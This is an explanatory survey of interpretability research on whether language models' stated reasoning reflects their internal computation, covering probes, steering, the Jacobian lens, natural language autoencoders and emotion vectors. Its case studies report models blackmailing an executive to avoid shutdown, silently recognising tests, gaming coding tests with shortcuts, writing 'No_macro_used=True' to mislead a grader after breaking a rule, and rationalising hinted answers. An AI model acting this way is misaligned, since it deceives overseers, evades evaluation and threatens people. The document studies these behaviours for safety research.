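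To test whether the direction affects the answer, the researchers added multiples of $w$ to the activations at every token after the prompt, pushing the model away from answers it had got right. As a control, they used random directions of the same length at right angles to $w$. For every model and task, $w$ changed more answers than the control did. The control also had a considerable effect, which often levelled off near 50 percent, as it would if the model were guessing.

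The reasoning that accompanied the changed answers was often flawed. In one example, the model originally stated a true premise and answered correctly. With the direction added, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that followed. In other cases, it stated correct facts and then gave an answer that contradicted them. Cox and colleagues argue that the steering can't simply have damaged the model, because choosing a false premise that supports the answer takes intact reasoning. Their argument is convincing for the Messi example but less so overall. When they had a second model classify 200 of these texts, it classified 108 as having false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow even from those premises.

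The intervention also continued up to the final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no" without changing a decision the model had already made. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question open. Stopping the intervention shortly before the answer would help distinguish the two effects.

### Reasoning models

The models in that study had not been specially trained to reason at length. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, which had been, the probe performed much worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly more answers than the control did. They suggest that reasoning models may determine more of the answer while generating the text.

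Other reasoning models were easier to steer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a search function. A probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Its predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning and then recovered. More than 80 percent of the early predictions agreed with those at the end.

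Adding or subtracting the corresponding direction at the highest strength changed between 11 and 79 percent of the decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. Steering with a direction for an unrelated true-or-false decision changed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally answered that it couldn't play music. After steering, its output suggested that the user might want the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100. Steering changed Qwen's decisions more often with reasoning switched on than off.

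An accurate early prediction may partly reflect how easy the decision was. Some prompts in one benchmark may list no tools, and a probe that detected the empty list would predict "no call" without detecting a decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) guards against this by comparing its probe with a predictor that uses only the text. For a model that can act or abstain, the probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning, close to the text-only predictor's 0.63, and rose to 0.976 only at the end. This result gives no sign that the model had decided before it reasoned.

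Question difficulty matters in large models too. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with a second model that read the chain of thought and reported when the text had indicated an answer. On MMLU's general exam questions, the probes could often predict the answer well before the text revealed it. On GPQA's harder science questions, the probes and the second model started near chance and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

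When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, a probe of its activations favoured one option with over 90 percent confidence from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe first favoured the answer that would be right for version 2, then changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question concerned version 3.

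Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation on MMLU. These made up 2.0 percent of the steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5 percent in the others. Such steps are more common when the model is less certain, but they are weak evidence of uncertainty in any single response. The figures don't support the abstract's stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe detects large shifts.

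*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* measured how far probes in the middle of a chain of thought detect only the option about to be mentioned. It trained two probes at the same positions, just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong option it was considering. The probe for that option was right 96.6 percent of the time, while the probe for the model's final answer was right only 22.1 percent of the time, barely above chance. But on MMLU questions, with a different model and a different type of probe, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option. Probes can therefore detect the next option instead of the final answer, but this doesn't explain every early prediction.

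Some studies examine when a model's answer stops changing. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that in four reasoning models, the first part of the reasoning usually determined whether the model would comply with a request or refuse it, and later reasoning rarely changed this. The paper notes that this needn't be a fault, since some requests are easy to judge. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the step after which a model would give the same answer if forced to stop. It cautions that later text may still have a function, because a step could change the model's probabilities without changing its top answer.

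### From an early answer to a false explanation

A model's stated reasons can be true even when its activations clearly represent the answer before it writes them. Haiku's activations represented pre-eclampsia before it mentioned the condition, and the rationale it then wrote was correct. An early answer shows that the model didn't need the written steps to reach it, but a probe for the answer can't show whether those steps describe how the model did reach it.

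The traced steps can differ from the stated ones even without any hint or pressure from the user. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of cases where the written reasoning was often sound and took account of the premises, but the model had already committed to an answer that did not reflect that reasoning.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained probes to detect the mismatch itself, where a chain of thought argues for a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, much as Haiku's did with the cosine. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted this about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, could detect it from the complete text. At the end of the reasoning, the probes did better than GPT-5-nano, but they may have been picking up information from the text the model had just written, a problem that *Why2Speak* points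 out. The early result is therefore more informative. It is still unclear which features these probes rely on and whether those features cause the rationalisation.

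## Reading concepts the model has not put into words

A probe can only detect what researchers trained it to detect. If a model treats a question as a test, probes won't reveal this unless someone has built one for it. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that put an activation into words without requiring researchers to choose a concept first. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) produces a ranked list of words, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a short description.

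### How the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the J-lens, a method for finding which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

Suppose we slightly change one number in the residual stream, at a middle layer and at one token. The later layers take the altered stream as input, so the change affects the last layer at that token, and attention can carry it to later tokens. If the change is small enough, doubling it doubles its effects. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. Each entry gives the change in one number at the last layer for each unit of change in one number at the middle layer. The model's matrix $W_U$ converts last-layer activations into a score for every token, so applying it to the change at the last layer shows which tokens'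 scores rise.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with the use it makes of that concept in the prompt. Take "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes with "8". Strengthening a "spider" direction here might raise the score for "spider" by 2 and the score for "8" by 4. In 999 prompts that have nothing to do with legs, the same change might still raise "spider" by 2 but do nothing for "8". The average over all thousand prompts would be 2 for "spider" and 0.004 for "8". (These numbers are invented.)

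Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian over a thousand passages of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in pre-training:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \geq t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last-layer activation at the same token or a later one. To read a new activation, they calculate

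$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Multiplying the activation by $J_\ell$ gives its average effect on the last layer. The norm step rescales the result, $W_U$ turns it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives the ranked list.

### Compared with the logit lens and an attribution graph

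An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to a middle-layer activation, as though $J_\ell$ changed nothing. This assumes that the middle layers represent concepts in the same format as the last layer, which works well near the end of the model but badly earlier on. For one question, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The top word in the J-lens list was "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but before that it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

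The J-lens does not show links between concepts, unlike an attribution graph such as the one for Dallas. If "Texas" appeared in its list, we would know that the activation tends to make the model say "Texas" in a wide range of contexts, but not what produced the activation or whether the answer depended on it. The J-lens takes little compute, since it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer and no transcoder. It is a good way to find concepts worth testing, but testing them still requires an intervention.

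### Counting to five

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the instruction "Count to five and introspect deeply." While the model counted to five, the J-lens list included "counting", along with "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. Words such as "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" ranked near the top until the last few layers, where the list switched to the next token of the output.

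Suppose someone then asked the model what it had been doing, and it replied, "I was keeping track of how far I had got and reflecting on my own consciousness." The list would support the first half of this reply fairly well, because the word "halfway" does not come from the prompt.

The second half has weaker support. The prompt asked for introspection, and that word may have brought related words to the top of the list without any reflection. In a separate experiment, the researchers had models copy a sentence while concentrating on an unrelated concept. The concept often reached the top of the J-lens list, but just mentioning it in the prompt worked almost as well as telling the models to concentrate on it.

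### Whether these concepts affect the answer

The J-lens assigns a direction in the activations to every token. To test whether the model uses a concept, the researchers measure how much of the activation lies along two of these directions, then exchange the amounts:

$$h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

The columns of $V$ are the two directions, $c$ holds the two amounts, and $\sigma$ swaps them. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything else in it would stay the same. Making this swap in the question about legs changed the answer from "8" to "6".

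In a repeat of the test on 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step, the swap produced the matching answer for 54 percent of questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", so that swapping it changed the answer without affecting any intermediate step. Swaps of intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swaps of answers, by about 17 percent of the model's depth. If both had worked by altering the answer, they should have taken effect at the same depth.

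Other parts of the activation might represent "spider" just as usefully. To test this, the researchers built representations of concepts without using the J-lens, then split each one into a part made from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. They ran two tests in which they swapped concepts using one part at a time. In the first, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. In the second, it answered 90 questions that each involved a step it did not state.

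| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest words | Answer changed to match the new intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| The J-lens part of each representation | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held at its normal value | 0% | 6% |

The J-lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of the representations in the first test and 10 to 15 percent in the second, but it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder has its effect mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-lens part. Gurnee and colleagues call this readable part of the activations the J-space. More exactly, it consists of all sums of a small number of J-lens directions, usually no more than 25.

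How well the swaps work depends on the subject. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in prompts that asked for facts about them. Swapping countries gave the matching answer in 42 of 48 cases, but swapping numbers never did. Across all four categories, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength. A failed swap is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't use a concept, especially a number.

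Experiments on the J-space also show that written steps can do work a model would otherwise have to do silently. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero, while its scores on multiple-choice exams barely changed. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. These results don't show how far an unaltered model relies on written steps, since it can also do the work silently.

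### Processing outside the readable part

A concept can appear in the J-lens list without affecting the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal activity. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was on the list about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence alone couldn't have shown which outputs depended on it. The results were similar for all eight passages.

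The model can also use information that never appears on the J-lens list. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text whose lines were roughly equal in length, it broke the lines in about the right place, although the list contained no numbers. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked for the length of a line. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines. If the model said it broke a line because the line had reached its usual length, the absence of numbers from the list would not show that this explanation was false.

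Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space handles flexible tasks and that practised ones can bypass it, but they can't predict which tasks will. This is a serious gap for safety monitoring, because a harmful habit that training has reinforced often enough might never show up in the J-space.

Some concepts are hard to read even when they are in the J-space. The J-lens only has directions for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. The researchers used passages that lead up to a chosen word to build an extension that covers longer words, but it sometimes gives the final answer too early. In about the first third of the model, the J-lens's lists are mostly noise. Either those layers contain no concepts ready to be put into words, or the J-lens can't read them. Even in later layers, some lists make no sense, and the researchers haven't measured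 how often this happens.

The lists also don't show how concepts fit together, which is the problem Chalmers raised about "kill" and "humans".

### What reportable means

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many of its processes at once. People can describe this information, reason with it and deliberately keep it in mind. Researchers often rely on people's verbal reports to tell whether information has reached the workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues likewise began by looking for representations that a model could put into words.

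The J-lens is defined by its effect on what the model says, so we should expect its directions to influence the model's reports. The directions also affected unspoken steps of reasoning, which was less predictable and is better evidence for the comparison with a workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that none of this shows whether Claude feels anything.

Even if the comparison is right, reporting a concept is different from reporting what caused a choice. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, a model might correctly report a concept it was using, such as "spider", and still give a false account of how it reached "8".

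### Turning an activation into a description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that can express more than single words. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One becomes the verbaliser, which receives an activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The other becomes the reconstructor, which sees only the description and tries to recover the original activation. Training reduces the average squared error,

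$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

where $V$ is the verbaliser, $z$ is the description it writes for the activation $h$, and $R$ is the reconstructor. At each step, the reconstructor learns to make better use of the descriptions, while reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a good reconstruction.

Without extra training, copies of the model wrote nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. To write these, Claude read pieces of text and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80 percent.

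### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The training objective doesn't require the description to be true. The verbaliser and the reconstructor could develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the sentences carries the information. The researchers tested for this by reordering and paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

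Invented details are a bigger problem. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser claimed that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text didn't mention. This false claim still points the reconstructor to the right subject. In the researchers' tests, deleting a false but related claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, so the objective can reward false statements.

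Deleting true claims did even more damage, but the differences were too noisy to show which individual claims were true. The share of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training, even though the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting general themes more than details and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

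The error rate could only be measured for claims about the text, which can be checked by reading it. A claim that the model suspects a trick is much harder to check. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could infer from an activation about shutdowns and affairs that suspicion would be natural, and report a suspicion that the activation doesn't contain.

A description can also reconstruct an activation well but omit important concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations. If the same is true of the models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, descriptions could explain 80 percent of the variance and still leave out every concept the model was reasoning with.

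Researchers can test a description by editing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model answered 42 and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. Adding this difference made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did.

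The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so the result supports the claim that the reward influenced the answer. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Recognising a test in the blackmail scenario

Developers test models in invented situations, and a model that recognises a situation as invented may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive plans to shut the assistant down and is having an affair. The scenario tests whether the assistant will blackmail the executive.

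Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to Sonnet 4.5 while it read the emails, before it had written anything. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early. "Leverage" and "scandal" appeared at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement.

They then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to tests and fiction, and ran the model 30 times on each of six versions of the scenario. The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 percent, up from 0 of 180.

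This is good evidence that recognising the test contributed to the model's behaviour, but how much it contributed is uncertain. The published rates compare the altered model with the unaltered one. Removing 28 equally active but unrelated directions as a further comparison would show how many of the 13 attempts came from general disruption. Removing "fake" and "fals" could also have made it harder for the model to recognise any kind of falsehood.

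The 71 percent also means that the model usually put the recognition into words, so an overseer who read its reasoning would have noticed it in most runs.

### Recognition that Opus 4.6 did not mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for cases where Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested but didn't say so. For each transcript, they chose 50 random tokens from the model's response and had a grader model read the NLA's descriptions of them. They counted a transcript as showing recognition of a test if any of its descriptions did. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent.

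The transcripts came from 16 evaluations, seven of which tested the model's behaviour and nine its abilities. In 10 of the 16, more than 5 percent of transcripts showed recognition. In seven of those 10, the model never said that it was being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the research, the rate was 16 percent in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, where it never mentioned being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the rate was 26 percent. (That account doesn't give the number of transcripts behind either figure.)

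The rate was below 1 percent in ordinary use of claude.ai by users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. It was 2 out of 50 conversations in Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and both were about designing evaluations.

The rates are hard to interpret because a transcript counts if any one of its 50 descriptions shows recognition. If each description independently had a 0.6 percent chance of showing it, about 26 percent of transcripts would count ($1 - 0.994^{50}$). So the SWE-bench figure could arise even if only a tiny fraction of the descriptions mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time, and they recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

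The comparisons mostly went as expected. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. In six evaluations, the researchers also steered the model with a direction derived from prompts that told the model it was being tested. Adding the direction raised the rate in all six, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

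The method also misses cases. In the blackmail scenario, it detected test recognition less often than the model openly expressed it. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention a test even next to the words in which Opus 4.6 said it was being tested. A low detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a model took a situation to be real.

Recognising a test is also different from acting on it. Some descriptions of SWE-bench transcripts named the benchmark, which may only mean that the model recognised a familiar type of problem. Unlike the results of the blackmail experiment, these rates don't show that the recognition changed what the model did.

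### When silence becomes a contradiction

An unspoken thought contradicts a model's stated reasoning only if the two can't both be true. If a model recognizes that it is being tested, refuses to blackmail someone and writes only "Blackmail is wrong", its explanation is incomplete, as it would be if the model had left out a hint. The altered Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail in 167 of 180 runs, and in most of these it gave ethical reasons without mentioning a test. If it had written that it believed the emails were genuine, or that only ethics had influenced it, that would have contradicted an unspoken recognition of the test.

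Opus 4.6 came closer to a contradiction when a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this by showing that the earlier answer influenced the response more than the tool's result did. Such a response leaves out the tool's actual result, and if it also attributes 491 to the tool, it makes a false statement about where the number came from.

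The NLA descriptions in this case also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore interpret these mentions as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

In other cases, we can tell that a statement is false without an NLA. During training, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model added this line to mislead whoever graded the task, not by mistake. NLAs often invent details, so that conclusion about intent needs support from another method.

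A single word from the J-lens can be harder to classify. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices. They then wrote the start of its reply, committing it to the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" rose in the J-lens list straight afterwards, yet in 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option. If the model had chosen animal welfare, writing "I prefer lower food prices" would contradict that choice, but arguing that lower prices help poor families would not, because someone can give good reasons for an option they don't favour.

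A concept can also be present all the time without bearing on a particular explanation. The researchers applied the J-lens to a model that Lindsey and colleagues had also studied, which had a hidden motive of exploiting reward-model biases. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's responses, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the motive. If the model said it had found the answer by multiplying the numbers, these words would not contradict that explanation. They would matter much more if the model said it had added chocolate to a recipe purely for the flavour, because Lindsey and colleagues had found that suppressing the motive could remove the chocolate.

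## A worked example: an answer that sounds nervous

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that its last answer was useless and that it had better not waste their time again. The user then writes that they are terrified of filling in a form wrongly, and asks how many working days there are between Monday the 3rd and Friday the 14th. The chatbot apologises twice, warns that it may well be mistaken, and suggests that the answer could perhaps be ten. When the user asks why it sounds so unsure, it replies that the question was ambiguous. (The conversation is invented, and so are all the numbers about it below.)

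The question really is ambiguous, because the user didn't say whether to count the first and last days. But the hesitant tone could have had other causes. The model might have been reacting to the user's harsh message, or treating the question as a possible test. It might also have imitated the question's anxious style, since models learn in pre-training to continue a text the way it began.

### Sampling, tracing and intervening

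We can't learn much from one reply, because the next reply to the same prompt might sound confident. Sampling 100 replies and counting the hesitant ones is better. The researchers should define "hesitant" beforehand, for example as containing an apology or at least two words such as "perhaps". The person counting shouldn't know which version of the prompt each reply came from. With the original prompt, 60 of the 100 replies are hesitant.

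If ambiguity is the main cause, most of these replies should become firm once the question says to count both days. If the harsh message is the main cause, deleting it should make most of them firm, and clarifying the question should make little difference.

The researchers also trace the word "sorry" back through the model with an attribution graph. Suppose the graph contains one feature for ambiguous questions and one for being criticised, and the criticism feature contributes far more. To test this, they suppress each feature in the original model. As a control, they suppress a random direction by the same amount.

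| Change | Hesitant replies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Clarify the question | 55 |
| Remove the harsh message | 20 |
| Suppress the ambiguity feature | 57 |
| Suppress the criticism feature | 22 |
| Suppress a random direction | 58 |

Clarifying the question lowers the count by 5, which could easily be chance. With 100 replies per version, the 95 percent interval for the drop runs from about −9 to 19 percentage points. The researchers would need about 1,500 replies per version to be likely to detect a real drop of 5 points. Removing the harsh message lowers the count by 40, with an interval from about 28 to 52 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for that drop.

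Suppressing features supports the same conclusion as deleting messages. Suppressing the criticism feature leaves 36 fewer hesitant replies than suppressing the random direction, while suppressing the ambiguity feature leaves only 1 fewer. The agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone because the two methods have different weaknesses. Deleting a message removes everything it conveyed, and suppressing a feature might disturb the model in ways unrelated to the feature's label.

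So the model's explanation is probably wrong about the main cause. Only 20 in 100 replies are hesitant without the harsh message, so at least 40 of the original 60 hesitant replies would presumably have been firm without it. The numbers don't identify a cause for the other 20 or so.

### What these numbers leave open

Ambiguity could still have mattered if the tests for it were flawed. The clarification might not have been clear to the model, or the ambiguity feature might be mislabeled. One way to check the feature is to ask ambiguous questions without any harsh message. A model will sometimes respond by asking what the user means. If suppressing the feature makes the model stop asking, the feature does roughly what its label suggests, and the 57 in the table becomes better evidence.

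Ambiguity may also have affected a different part of the reply. "Ten, if you count both days" is a sensible response to an ambiguous question, but "I'm so sorry, I may be wrong" is not obviously a response to ambiguity. Counting apologies and qualifications together could hide an effect on the qualifications, so it would be better to count them separately.

The word "criticism" also covers both the user's rudeness and the user's claim that the previous answer was bad. That claim is a reasonable ground for being less confident about the next answer. A polite message with the same content would separate the effects of the two. If the replies stayed hesitant, "I was less sure because you told me I had been wrong" would be a much better explanation than one about the user's tone.

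Imitation could explain some of the remaining 20 replies, and the researchers could test this by rewriting the question in a calm style. Suspicion of a test is harder to rule out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two ways of looking for suspicion that the model doesn't express. One used a direction computed from prompts that call the situation a test and matching prompts that don't. The other used written descriptions of activations, like those an NLA produces. The direction was noisy and its readings correlated only weakly with the descriptions, so a low reading in our example would be weak evidence that the model didn't suspect a test. The descriptions indicated such suspicion in only seven of about 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions, which suggests that it is rare in ordinary use.

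Some hesitation may come from training rather than the prompt. When people ask Mythos Preview about its own experiences, it often replies that it doesn't know what it is. Anthropic examined these replies with influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples contributed to an output. The estimates often pointed to training data about uncertainty over whether models are conscious, a cause that editing the prompt would not have uncovered.

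The table's count of hesitant replies measures only their tone. It doesn't show whether a concept such as "nervous" was active inside the model, or whether that concept caused the tone. Answering both questions still wouldn't establish whether the model felt anything.

### How Anthropic built emotion vectors

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, from April 2026, describes a search for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". They had the model write short stories in which characters experience each emotion, then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. From the activations they worked out an emotion vector for each word, which is a direction in the activations that tracks the emotion concept.

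The vectors come from contrasting activations on different stories. The simplest such contrast subtracts the average activation on all the other stories from the average on stories about nervous characters, which removes whatever the stories have in common. The yes-or-no direction of Cox and colleagues is also a difference between two averages.

A contrast like this can capture more than the emotion. Stories about nervous people probably contain more exams and job interviews than stories about proud people, so the "nervous" vector might partly represent exams. Anthropic therefore ran the vectors over a large, varied collection of documents and found that each was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion.

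A stricter check used prompts that differed only in a number. In each, a user said they had taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active. Because the other words stayed the same, the vectors can't merely be responding to emotional vocabulary. They might still be responding to danger rather than fear, since the two usually occur together.

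*Do LLMs "Feel"?*, a separate study of which model components produce emotional expression, also tried to rule out vocabulary as an explanation. The researchers used input texts with no emotion words and guided the model to express different emotions in response. The content of the texts therefore can't explain the differences in activations, though the guidance still has to differ from one emotion to another.

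### Whose emotion a vector tracks

The user in our example is terrified, so the "nervous" vector might be active only because the model is reading about a nervous person. Anthropic found that these vectors are mostly local, meaning they track whichever emotion is most relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. While Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to tracking Claude's.

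The blackmail scenario shows such a change within one transcript. The "desperate" vector was active while the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet about his affair. It was active again later, when the model, playing the assistant, reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. It returned to its usual level when the model went back to routine emails. According to the Mythos Preview card, the vectors apply to any character in the text, including the user, and Anthropic didn't find a special encoding for the assistant's own emotions.

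The best place to measure activations for the nervous reply is the token just before it begins, because Anthropic reports that activations there predict the emotional content of the text that follows. In one of the Sonnet 4.5 examples, a user wrote that everything was terrible, and the "loving" vector became active before and during the model's sympathetic answer. Since the user hadn't expressed love, the vector was tracking the answer.

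The emotional tone of a question doesn't necessarily carry over into the reply. The Mythos Preview card compares two versions of a question about conversations ending, one phrased more positively than the other. The more positive version produced more positive activations while the model was reading it, but the difference had disappeared by the start of the reply, and only a slight one returned in a later paragraph. This is a single example about a different topic, but it is a reason not to assume that the anxious question explains the remaining hesitation.

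Even a reading taken just before the reply is ambiguous. An active "nervous" vector could mean that the model represents the assistant as nervous, or just that the model is about to write in a nervous style.

### What steering changed

Anthropic found that steering with emotion vectors changed a model's decisions as well as its wording, so the vectors do more than set the style. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 pairs of activities and asked it to choose one from each. The pairs came from a list of 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. Vectors for pleasant emotions tended to be more active for the activities the model preferred. Adding such a vector while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

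The researchers then tested steering on an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 in a set of blackmail scenarios. Without steering, this version resorted to blackmail 22 percent of the time, while the released version rarely does. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Moderate amounts of "anger" also raised it, but with a lot of "anger", the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. The vectors had different effects that mostly fit the emotions they are named for, so general damage to the model is not a good explanation for all of them.

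The result most relevant to our example is that weakening the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, as though the model had become less hesitant to act. A company that suppressed this vector because customers disliked the apologetic tone might therefore also make the model less cautious. Whether this would happen outside the blackmail scenarios is unknown, but it would be worth testing first.

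### Desperation that doesn't show in the text

In this example, we start from an answer's nervous tone and look for its cause. An emotion concept can also affect a model's behaviour while the tone stays calm.

Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. One asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. The model then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but didn't work for lists in general. Activation of the "desperate" vector started low, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

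Across a set of similar tasks, adding "desperate" made cheating more common and adding "calm" made it less common. Reducing "calm" also led to cheating, along with outbursts in capital letters and open remarks about whether to cheat. Adding "desperate" increased cheating as much as reducing "calm" did, but some of the resulting transcripts showed no emotion, and their reasoning read as methodical.

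If the model had said in one of these calm transcripts that it took the shortcut because it was the most efficient approach, a reader would have had little reason to doubt it. The experiment shows that a representation of desperation can change what a model does without being detectable in its text. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers added the representation themselves.

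The Mythos Preview card compares internal and expressed emotion without steering. Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending. A second model judged how much emotion each response expressed, and the researchers compared these scores with the emotion vectors. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is). Even at 0.46, one measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

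In some responses, the vectors indicated negative emotion but the judge did not. In most of these, the model described an emotion without expressing it. In one, it described something like resistance that was "not distress exactly". The judge gave this a low score for expressed emotion, but the activation of depression-related concepts was two standard deviations above average. The high activation could be a sign of hidden distress, but it could also occur if the vector responds to writing about distress.

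### Answer thrashing and repeated failure

The card also covers answer thrashing, in which a model intends to write one word or number but writes another, notices the mistake, and makes it again, often expressing growing anger or distress. In one example from the unofficial notes *Answer Thrashing*, a model concluded that the answer was 405 or 810 but repeatedly wrote 81.0 milliwatts, and exclaimed that it kept writing the wrong number.

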